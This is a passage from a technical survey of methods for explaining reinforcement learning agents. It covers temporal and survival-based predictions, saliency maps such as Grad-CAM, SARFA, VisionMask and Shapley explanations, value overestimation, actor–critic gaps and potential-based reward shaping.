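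If an event has an independent chance of 0.2 at every step, the chance that it happens within five steps is about 0.67. This is the sum of the probabilities that it first occurs at each step, which are 0.2, 0.16, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08. Adding the ordinary probabilities for the five steps instead gives 1, which a reader could mistake for certainty.

Statisticians have long studied such predictions in survival analysis, for example to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. In *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, Maystre and Russo (2022) combined it with a method from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the prediction for the next state. Their model learns the hazard, the probability that the event happens at step $k$ if it hasn't happened before. In the example above, the hazard is 0.2 at every step, even though the probability that the event first happens at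 step $k$ falls as $k$ grows. The probability that the event has not happened by step $k$ is the product of one minus the hazard at each step up to $k$.

Survival analysis can also use records that end before the event occurs. If a simulation stops after 30 steps and the taxi has not refuelled, the run still shows that the first refuelling comes after step 30. Leaving out such runs would make the event seem to come sooner than it does.

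Maystre and Russo compared their method with models that learn directly from the observed times. Their method usually needed fewer sequences to reach the same accuracy on simulated data and one set of patient records, but it had no clear advantage on a second set of patient records. They attributed this to the patients' condition not developing in ways that helped prediction.

Their supplement extends the method to a chosen first action followed by a fixed policy, which is what a contrast requires. It uses the next action in the recording, so it describes the policy that gathered the data. Substituting the explained agent's own next action would make it describe that agent. (The supplement's pseudocode also sets the first target to 1 when the event has not happened, which is the wrong way round. The algorithm in the main text has it right.)

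The supplement also links survival to Q-values. If an agent earns 1 point for every step before a machine breaks, its undiscounted Q-value is the sum of the survival probabilities over those steps. A machine that is certain to break at step 6 and one that is equally likely to break at step 1 or step 11 both give a value of 5, even though they would need very different maintenance plans.

*Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (Vargas Vieyra and Frossard, 2024) adapted the approach to larger neural networks. It takes the targets from a second network that slowly follows the main one. This gave better and less variable predictions than taking them from the main network, which changes constantly. The method did best on datasets with long sequences.

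#### Why a running total is easier to learn

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020) found in *C-Learning* that it is easier to predict whether an agent reaches a goal within $h$ steps than whether it does so in exactly $h$ steps. On a checkerboard, an agent that starts on a dark square and moves one square at a time can be on a light square only after an odd number of steps. The probability of reaching a goal in exactly $h$ steps therefore jumps up and down as $h$ grows, which makes it harder for a network to learn.

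The probability of success by a deadline can also distinguish two actions that have nearly the same Q-value. If a goal is five steps away and a wrong first move adds two more, the Q-values with a discount factor of 0.99 are 0.95 and 0.93, but the probabilities of arriving within five steps are 1 and 0.

The agent in *C-Learning* adapts its behaviour to the deadline. In one example, a mouse runs close to a cat when it has little time and takes a safer route when it has more. Predictions for different deadlines therefore describe different behaviours, so together they don't show when events would happen for an agent that always follows the same policy.

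For a fixed policy, the probability that an event has happened cannot fall over time. *EigenSafe* (2025), which assesses the safety of robots, makes the equivalent point that the probability of having stayed safe cannot rise. A learned curve that moves in the wrong direction must therefore contain an error. One could build the network to prevent this, but Naderian and colleagues found that doing so hurt performance for their predictions.

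#### Two ways to get the wrong probability

Predictions can fail when the training target leaves out the horizon. In one experiment, *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) trained a network to predict whether Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, would avoid falling. The target was 0 after a fall and the next state's prediction otherwise, and the network classified every state as unsafe.

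A prediction of 0 everywhere fits this rule perfectly, so nothing in the training raised the predictions for safe states. The method addresses this by adding a set of target states that count as success. A fixed horizon should also help, because a robot that is still standing has a probability of exactly 1 of surviving the next zero steps, and predictions for longer horizons can be learned from that value.

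The choice of data can also change what a predicted probability means. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state in exactly $t$ steps, and the probability of staying safe up to the horizon. Its predictor learns from everything the agent has done, not just from runs of one policy, so that it covers more of the environment. This may help an agent learn caution, but the predictions would probably overstate the danger if used to explain the finished agent, because the data includes mistakes from early training that the agent no longer makes.

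### Whole distributions and error bars

TPD predicts an average for each step. In a thesis that builds on TPD, Salomonsson predicts the whole distribution of the outcome at each step. Towers and colleagues suggest predicting distributions for rewards too, so that a reward's size can be separated from its probability. Salomonsson tested the method on Cart Pole and on a simulated mobile network in which the agent adjusts the tilt of antennas. When the method was also used to choose actions, it performed about as well as standard methods, but this does not by itself show that the predicted distributions are accurate.

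An earlier method, the Laplace code in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, has a similar aim. It learns predictions for many discount factors and reward sizes, and one can use these predictions to recover all the possible rewards at every future time.

For a yes-or-no event, a distribution at each step adds nothing to TPD, because the event's probability already determines the distribution. Separate distributions for steps 3 and 7 also don't show whether the robot visits the charger at both steps, so the first visit still needs its own prediction.

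Some applications also need the time in seconds, and steps may vary in length. For these cases, *Multi-state model with temporal-consistent survival analysis for homogeneous Markov chains* (2026) estimates the probability that the event occurs at the first change of state, the second, and so on. It then combines these probabilities with the distribution of the time taken by each number of changes, and bounds the resulting error.

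A distribution of outcomes shows the model's learned estimate of how random the environment is, but not how reliable that estimate is. A probability of 0.5 could come from 10,000 examples of the foil or from two, and the user should trust it much more in the first case.

One remedy is to train several predictors and see where they disagree. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains networks with different starting weights to predict the probability that a robot stays safe over the next $H$ steps. Wide disagreement about a foil would be a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because the predictors all learn from the same data and may all be wrong where that data is missing.

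Much of the recent work on uncertainty concerns the total reward, not when rewards arrive. *Value Flows* (2025) estimates the full distribution of the total and identifies the states where the total varies most. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) puts an interval around the total that a policy will earn. It sets aside part of the data, measures the model's prediction errors on that part, and uses them to set the interval's width.

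The same idea could put error bars on the predicted time of an event. If the taxi arrived within three steps of the predicted time in 90% of held-out runs, a prediction of nine steps could become "between 6 and 12 steps". The 90% would be an average over situations like those in the held-out runs, and the interval could be right much less often in individual states. An interval for a foil would need held-out runs that begin with the foil and then follow the agent's policy, and ordinary recordings of the agent don't include such runs.

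## Saliency maps and what they can answer

A saliency map shows which parts of the current input most affect an agent's output, whereas a forecast of rewards or events describes what an action is expected to lead to. A developer can usually make a saliency map for a trained agent without retraining it or naming features in advance.

### Blurring a patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made maps by removing information from one small part of the screen and measuring how much the agent's output changed. A grey square would remove information too, but its edges would add something new to the picture, so they blur the patch instead:

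$$I'_t=I_t\odot(1-M_{ij})+A(I_t)\odot M_{ij}$$

Here $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it. The mask $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 around it, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame, blurred around $(i,j)$. If the ball in Pong is there, the agent becomes less certain of the ball's position.

Their agents have one output for the policy and another for the critic, so each pixel gets two scores:

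$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\big\lVert u(I_t)-u(I'_t)\big\rVert^2\qquad\qquad S_v=\tfrac12\big(v(I_t)-v(I'_t)\big)^2$$

The list $u$ contains the scores the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities, and $v$ is the critic's estimate of the state value. Blurring an 80 by 80 frame around every fifth pixel in each direction produces 256 blurred copies.

The first map shows which parts of the frame affect the action scores, and the second shows which parts affect the value estimate. The critic doesn't choose the actions, so a part of the frame that is bright in the second map may have no influence on what the agent does.

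Even the first map can highlight a patch that has no effect on the choice of action. If blurring a patch raises the scores of all four actions by 1, the patch gets a saliency of 2, although each action's probability stays the same. The maps also can't show when an agent acts because something is absent. A car may change lanes because the next lane is empty, but an empty lane looks the same after blurring.

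Greydanus and colleagues tested whether the maps find information an agent uses by adding pixels to the top of the screen that indicated an expert agent's most likely action. They trained one set of agents with these hints and a control set with random values in the same pixels. Both sets played well, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly distinguished them, because only the first set depended on the hints.

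The maps also helped explain why a Ms Pacman agent played badly. Its choices depended on the corridors but not on the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

### Following gradients

An alternative to blurring patches one by one is to compute the gradient, which gives an output's sensitivity to every pixel at once. Greydanus and colleagues used blurring because gradient maps were hard to read. A gradient can point towards a change that makes no visual sense, such as scattered specks that would never appear in the game.

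Grad-CAM, a popular method from image recognition, gives smoother maps by working with larger units than pixels. A convolutional layer in a network turns the picture into a stack of grids $A^1,A^2,\dots$, each of which has high values where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM picks one output $y$ of the network, such as the Q-value of one action, and calculates how much each grid raises it on average. It then adds up the grids with these weights:

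$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y'}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{x,y'}}\qquad\qquad L_{x,y'}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k w_k A^k_{x,y'}\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and $(x,y')$ is the position of a cell. The map $L$ shows where there are patterns that increase this output. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can be near zero for an object whose removal would change the output a lot.

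### Only what bears on the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that such maps mark things that have little to do with the action being explained. In one of their chess positions, the engine Stockfish plays white and moves its bishop to b6, trapping black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes white's position much worse whatever the move, so methods that measure changes in value mark it as important.

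Their method, SARFA, asks how much a piece affects the chosen move compared with the other moves. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $s'$ the state without the piece. SARFA first turns the Q-values into relative values and measures the drop for the chosen action:

$$P(s,a)=\frac{e^{q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)}}\qquad\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

It then repeats the first calculation without the chosen action and measures how much the relative values of the remaining actions have shifted. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero if nothing has shifted. The score combines the two numbers:

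$$K=\frac{1}{1+D}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose that the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and two other moves have 1 each.

| Effect of removing the piece | Drop in the chosen move's Q-value | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|
| All three moves lose 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move loses 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| One other move gains 2 | 0 | 0.46 |

The first row is like white's queen, and SARFA rightly ignores it. The third is like a black pawn on c6 in the same position. Removing this pawn would make a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant, and $K$ is meant to lower the score in such cases. Here it hardly does, since the score would be 0.50 without any penalty.

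The pawn may be irrelevant to the question "why b6?", but it is a large part of the answer to "why b6 and not b4?", because it makes b4 the worse move. SARFA contrasts the chosen action with all the others together, so it gives less weight to reasons that concern one particular foil.

Like the gap between two Q-values, the saliency scores depend on the scale of the rewards. If removing a piece lowers the chosen move's Q-value from 2 to 1.5, the piece's score is 0.22. If every reward were multiplied by ten, the score would be 0.03.

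Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than the earlier maps did. This is evidence that the maps make sense to chess players, but weaker evidence of how the engine chose its move, since it may reach the same move by evaluating other pieces.

They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, 41% with the blur method's maps and 25% with maps of the drop in Q-value. Evidently, players can do worse with a map that marks the wrong pieces than with no map. However, the paper's text describes the Q-value maps as slightly better than no map, which contradicts these figures.

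### Asking a map "why down and not up?"

The drone that prefers four coins to a treasure chest is a useful test case because we know its exact values. Suppose we remove whole objects instead of blurring pixels, and the drone values each altered map correctly. If we removed any one coin, flying down would be worth less than the 3.26 for flying up, so the drone would go for the chest and the state value would fall from 3.52 to 3.26. If we removed the chest, the drone would still fly down and the state value would stay at 3.52.

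A saliency map of the state value would therefore mark the four coins equally and leave the chest blank, even though the user asked about the chest.

One can repair this by making a map of the difference between two Q-values:

$$S_{a,b}=\big[q(s,a)-q(s,b)\big]-\big[q(s',a)-q(s',b)\big]$$

A positive score means that the object favours $a$ over $b$, and a negative score means the opposite.

| Object removed | Saliency for the state value | Saliency for "down" minus "up" |
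|---|---|---|
| First coin | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Second coin | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Third coin | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Fourth coin | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Chest | 0 | −3.26 |

The last column is a contrastive explanation in terms of objects. The coins speak for flying down and the chest for flying up, and here the scores even add up to the difference of 0.26. (They do so because each object affects only one route and adds a fixed amount. In most games the effects of objects overlap.)

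The map still doesn't show what an action would lead to or when, so a user can't see from it that the drone would collect the chest if it flew up, or that it would have to wait to do so. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that saliency maps explain a decision by the current state alone and leave out other possible causes, such as the agent's plan, its goal or outside events.

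### A map for one future reward

If an agent predicts its reward for each future step separately, a saliency map can show which parts of the input matter to the reward expected at a particular time. Towers and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to individual expected rewards from a Breakout agent retrained with temporal reward decomposition. For the reward expected at the next step, the map was brightest at the ball. For the most distant reward, about 40 steps away, the bricks mattered more than the ball.

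This makes sense because the ball's current position determines whether it is about to hit a brick, and the remaining bricks determine what it can hit later. An ordinary map of the Q-value would mix these two influences.

Towers and colleagues normalised each map before subtracting one from the other, so the difference shows how the relative importance of the ball and bricks changes, but not how much reward the agent expects. A reward that the agent hardly expects can produce a map as bright as one it is almost certain to get, so readers need the list of expected rewards alongside the maps.

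One could also combine both repairs and map the difference between two actions at a single future step. In the Seaquest example, firing brings an early reward and waiting brings a later one, so the map for the step with the early reward should mark the target. If it marked something else, a developer would have reason to investigate.

### Changing the game to check the claim

The story about the ball and the bricks is plausible, but so are many other stories people have told about saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. Forty were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

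Atrey and colleagues tested three claims by changing the game itself. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can move an object or change the score, and the program then draws the new screen as usual. Blurring, by contrast, changes only the pixels and produces images that would never appear in the game. If the agent has learned the concept in the claim, the saliency should still track that concept in the changed game.

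The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, the gaps it makes in the brick wall to let the ball bounce around behind the bricks. The tunnel was bright in the original saliency map. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter in some positions and fainter in others. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

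The second claim was that the agent in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, might use the displayed score to guide its route, because the saliency maps often highlighted the score as brightly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then collected less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the change. But the brightness of the score in the saliency maps stayed much the same throughout, and its correlation with the loss of reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

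The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the saliency map as they approach the player. The researchers had this impression from watching the game, but they found little sign of it across 1,000 frames. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation between brightness and distance in the expected direction (−0.28). This correlation disappeared when the researchers moved that enemy nearer and further away themselves.

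Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, and that explanations need other evidence. The three cases support this advice, but they don't all show a fault in the maps. In Amidar, the score did affect how the agent played, as the map suggested, and only the brightness was uninformative. The Breakout agent may have learned to aim at tunnels on the one side where it usually made them. If so, the map was right about the network, and the general claim was wrong. The tests cover only one type of agent in two games, so they show that such claims can fail but not how often.

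Later evaluations have often addressed the narrower question of whether a map marks the pixels that the network uses. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares several kinds of map this way. A good result would not answer Atrey and colleagues' criticism, because a map can mark the right pixels and still lead people to a false explanation involving tunnels.

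### Training a network to draw the mask

Blurring one patch at a time has another weakness, since two patches may matter only in combination. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, therefore train a separate network, VisionMask, to draw a whole mask at once. For each frame it produces one mask per action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Laying the mask $m_i$ for action $i$ over the frame $s$ gives

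$$s_i=s\odot m_i+r\odot(1-m_i)$$

where $r$ is a picture of the game's background. The agent itself doesn't change. VisionMask learns from the agent's reactions to these pictures, and its training has three aims:

- **Contrast between actions:** With the mask for the chosen action, the agent should still choose that action. With the mask for any other action, it should not.
- **Contrast between features:** If the agent sees only what the mask for the chosen action hides, it should have no preference and give all actions the same probability.
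- **Size:** The masks should be small. Otherwise VisionMask could simply show the agent the whole frame.

Zuo and colleagues tested it on six games and driving simulations. They compared it with the blur method, SARFA and three methods for image classifiers, including RISE, which hides random parts of a picture, and Explainer, which also trains a network to draw masks. One measure was how often the agent chose the same action when it saw only the masked picture:

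| | VisionMask | Explainer | RISE | SARFA | Blur method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9% | 92.2% | 80.5% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Enduro | 98.7% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 44.8% | 44.6% |
| Ms Pacman | 98.7% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 42.4% | 46.1% |
| VizDoom | 87.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| Highway driving | 98.1% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 97.6% | 92.7% |

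They also tracked the probability of the chosen action as they added pixels to an empty picture in order of importance, or removed them from the original. VisionMask did best on both tests in every environment, except that RISE was slightly better at removal in Super Mario Bros. VisionMask's masks were less stable than RISE's when the picture changed slightly, but RISE's maps are stable because they mark nearly everything.

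The table makes the older methods look worse than they are. VisionMask is trained to preserve the agent's choice, whereas the blur method only measures sensitivity and was not designed to produce masks. The comparison with Explainer is fairer, and there the gain is 1 to 9 percentage points.

A high score also leaves some doubt about the reasons for a choice. The agent has never met these masked pictures in play, and VisionMask can learn whatever pattern makes the agent choose the right action. That pattern need not be what led to the choice in the full picture. The test by Atrey and colleagues, in which the game itself changes, would help to settle this. (Zuo and colleagues also asked 63 people whether the masks helped them understand the agent. Over 89% said yes, but the survey did not test their understanding.)

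A user with a foil in mind could compare the masks for the chosen action and the foil. The foil's mask deserves less trust, because training in a given state requires only that it not lead to the chosen action, so it may not lead to the foil either. Like the other maps, the masks contain no information about what happens next. Zuo and colleagues hope to combine them with information about the agent's goals and future rewards.

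### The action, the estimate and the result

To ask which features matter, one must specify what they matter for. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argue in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that earlier work confused a feature's effect on the value estimate with its effect on how well the agent performs. Their later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), develops the approach further and separates a feature's effects on the agent's action, the value estimate and the actual result.

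All three use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features of a state are the members, and $f(C)$ is the result when only the features in the set $C$ are known. With $n$ features in the full set $F$, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(C\cup\{i\})-f(C)\big]$$

This is the average change in the result when feature $i$ becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. The shares add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. The three explanations differ only in $f$:

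- **Action:** $f(C)$ is the probability of the action, averaged over all the states the agent visits that match the known features.
- **Estimate:** $f(C)$ is the estimated state value, averaged in the same way.
- **Result:** $f(C)$ is the expected sum of rewards if the agent has to act on the known features alone whenever it is in this state, and follows its normal policy everywhere else.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driverless car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. Turning left would have been just as good, because both roads reach the destination in the same number of steps. At the second junction, the sign shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The car turns left, and turning right would take it off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for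 arriving, so the state values at the first and second junctions are 8 and 9.

| | First junction: arrow | First junction: distance | Second junction: arrow | Second junction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value estimate | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Actual result | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign determines where the car turns but doesn't affect how well it does. At the second, without either feature, the car would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected result would fall from 9 to 4. Either feature alone prevents this, so they share the 5 points.

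A map made by hiding one feature at a time would be blank at both junctions, because the car could still use the arrow or the distance, whichever was still visible. Shapley values avoid this mistake because their calculation also includes the case where both are hidden.

The value estimate can be even more misleading than in this example. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so every state has a value of 0. Suppose the opponent has two in a row and the agent has to block. No square affects the value estimate, so a saliency map of the value would be blank. The explanation of the actual result highlights the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

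Knowing a feature can also worsen an agent's result. In the taxi problem, a taxi that knows the destination but not where its passenger is waiting tends to drive to the destination first, so the destination has a negative share in the result before the pick-up. These shares are easy to misread. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues interpreted the shares of the taxi's two coordinates the wrong way round, and they corrected the mistake in 2025.

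The method has a more basic problem with correlated features. In the table, the distance gets as much credit as the arrow. It would get the same credit if the car's program read only the arrow, because someone who knows the distance can work out which way this car will turn. Filling in unknown features independently of the known ones avoids this, since a feature the program ignores then gets no credit. But it also creates signs that don't exist, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of 2 miles, and the car's reaction to them may mean nothing. Beechey and colleagues prefer to fill in unknown features based on the known ones, and ask users to keep the assumption in mind.

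Calculating exact Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. Their largest example, a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, requires an average over the states for each of 65,536 sets of features. Every further feature doubles the number of sets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the averages and the Shapley values, so that one network can serve all states and continue learning when the policy changes. They prove that the estimates are exact if the networks are flexible enough and reach the best possible fit, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

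Of the three explanations, the one for the actual result comes closest to including consequences, but it still describes a change in a total. Beechey and colleagues note that other outcomes could replace the total. If the outcome were the probability of arriving within ten steps, for example, the shares would show which features the car needs to be on time.

### Masking moments instead of pixels

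In a long episode, it can be hard to know which steps to examine. StateMask, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this by masking time steps. At each step, a second network uses the state of the game to either let the agent act or replace its action with a random one. This network is trained to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the agent's expected total reward close to what it was. The steps at which it lets the agent act are the ones that determined the episode's outcome.

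This method needs no Q-values and, unlike the spread between the best and worst Q-values, it accounts for steps that matter together. Suppose a taxi passes two petrol stations and has to refuel at one of them. Missing either station matters little if the taxi stops at the other, so the spread is small at both. If random actions made the taxi miss both, it would run out of fuel, so the mask network has to leave the agent's actions in place at at least one station.

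Because the total reward should neither rise nor fall, training also pushes the network to leave serious mistakes in place. If the agent steers into a wall at a step where most random actions would have avoided it, replacing that action would raise the reward. An important step may therefore contain either a good action or a serious mistake, and the mask alone doesn't show which. To find out, a developer can replay the episode from that step with a different action.

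## When value estimates mislead

Many of the explanations so far use an agent's value estimates as reasons for its actions. But an agent can perform well even if its estimates are wrong, don't affect its choices, or add up rewards that mean little to the person asking for an explanation.

### Why estimates run high

An agent constantly tests its value estimate for its preferred action by taking that action and observing the result. A contrastive explanation also needs a value for the foil, which the agent may have tried only a few times early in training. Ruggeri and colleagues found the largest errors for such actions.

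The errors also tend to push Q-values upwards. The maximum in a DQN's target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')$, picks the action with the highest estimate and uses that same estimate as the action's value. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that this favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high.

Suppose that four actions are each worth exactly 10, and that each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the four estimates is 10.6 on average. With $m$ actions, the average excess is $(m-1)/(m+1)$. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that holds whatever causes the errors. If all $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors add up to zero and have mean square $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.

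In the same example, the other three estimates average 9.8. A user who asks why the agent preferred its action to one of the others would, on average, be told of an advantage of 0.8 that doesn't exist. The agent picks whichever action has the highest estimate, so this kind of error always makes its choice look better than it was.

The excess also spreads backward, because the inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an excess of 0.6 added at every step of a very long run would build up to about 59. An equal excess for every action would cancel when actions are contrasted, but van Hasselt and colleagues note that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, so the agent can learn the wrong preferences.

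"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" includes an experiment that resembles the case of a foil the agent has rarely tried. For each of ten equally good actions, the experiment fitted a curve to the true values, leaving out two neighbouring states per action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve matched all the values it was given but was less accurate in the states left out, and the overestimates grew.

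"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN's value estimates in Atari games with the discounted rewards that the trained agents collected. In the six games shown, the estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimation began. The paper's remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from an older copy of the network.

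The two copies of the network in Double DQN still share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) therefore trains two sets of Q-values and uses each to evaluate the actions chosen by the other. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it in 47 of 57 Atari games.

A foil's estimate can also be too low. An agent that is still learning will probably try an action it overrates and discover the error, but it may avoid an action it underrates and never correct the estimate. If a simulator is available, one can check the foil's estimate by starting many runs with the foil and averaging the rewards that follow, much as van Hasselt and colleagues checked DQN's estimates.

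Temporal reward decomposition also chooses the next action in its targets this way. An entry for five steps ahead can accumulate errors from only five such choices. The tail is trained partly on its own earlier estimates, so errors can keep accumulating there. Much of the excess is therefore likely to be in the tail, which the published plots omit.

### A critic that doesn't choose

In many agents, a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions. During training, the critic's estimates help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and the actor changes accordingly. After training, deleting the critic would not change the agent's behaviour. The critic's estimates therefore helped shape that behaviour during training, but they don't cause the trained agent's individual actions. Many critics also estimate only state values, so they provide no estimate for the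 foil.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives an example in which the actor and critic need different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, five parts remain and the discount factor is 1. If the agent makes no mistakes, the state value is 5 whether the next part is good or defective. A perfect critic therefore only needs to know how many parts remain, while the actor only needs to know whether the next part is defective, which is also the reason a user would want to hear for the agent's decision.

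They also measured this difference in agents trained on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. Compared with a network shared by both, separate networks changed the information in the actor's and critic's internal features as follows:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
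| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states follow one another | −96% | +324% |

The second row shows that the actor's features also contain a good deal of information about value, so an explanation from the critic may often be right. But someone has to test whether the feature it mentions affects the actor, for example by changing that feature and seeing whether the action changes.

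The same gap appears when researchers explain a language model through its reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons of answers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) look for the comparisons that led a model to give a bad answer. They reason that if the model gave the answer, the reward model must score it highly, so explaining the high score is enough.

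That doesn't follow, because training also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best policy under both pressures gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B scores 1 point higher. With $\beta=1$, the trained model still gives A 77% of the time. A is the usual answer because it was common to begin with, despite its lower score. Liu and colleagues did improve their models by removing the influence of the comparisons they had found, so the method is useful even though its premise can fail.

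### The same behaviour with different timing

Even exact values for a network that does choose the actions can give a misleading answer to "when?". The rewards are whatever the designer decided to pay, and they may include hints like the shaping rewards in Lunar Lander. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add hints without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and changes the reward at each step to

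$$r'_n=r_n+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1})-\Phi(s_n)$$

Over a whole run, the added terms almost entirely cancel. The potential of each later state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounts match:

$$\sum_{n\ge0}\gamma^n\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1})-\Phi(s_n)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

(This requires a potential of zero once the episode has ended. In an endless task, a discount factor below 1 and bounded potentials are enough.) The new Q-value is therefore

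$$q'_\pi(s,a)=q_\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in state $s$, so the differences in value between actions don't change, and neither does the agent's preference. The expected reward at each step can still change a great deal.

The drone shows how much. Let the potential be 0 at the start and along the coin route. On the way up to the chest, let the four successive states have potentials of 3.43, 3.61, 3.80 and 4, which is what the chest is worth from each of them. With a discount factor of 0.95, the undiscounted rewards become:

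| Route | Now | In 1 step | In 2 steps | In 3 steps | In 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, with or without shaping | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.52 |
| Up, without shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.26 |
| Up, with shaping | 3.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

The first step up now earns $0.95\times3.43=3.26$. At the end, the drone gains 4 points for the chest and loses its potential of 4, so the two cancel.

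Both drones fly down, and both estimate that doing so is worth 0.26 more than the alternative. A temporal explanation of the first drone's choice would be that the coins start to come in sooner than the chest. A temporal explanation of the second's would be that it gives up an immediate 3.26 points for four smaller rewards later. Both explanations are correct for the rewards each drone received in training, but only the first matches what a passenger would see, because the chest takes four steps to reach.

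The cancellation also makes the hint safe. If the drone received a bonus of 3.26 for each step up and no penalty for coming back down, it could collect the bonus forever by flying up and down. With the potential, going back brings a penalty of 3.43 one step later, which is exactly 3.26 after discounting. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

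Watching the two kinds of agent learn may not be enough to tell them apart. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential. Under a broad class of action-selection rules, the two behave indistinguishably throughout training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that leave a task's best policies unchanged, so potentials are only one source of this ambiguity.

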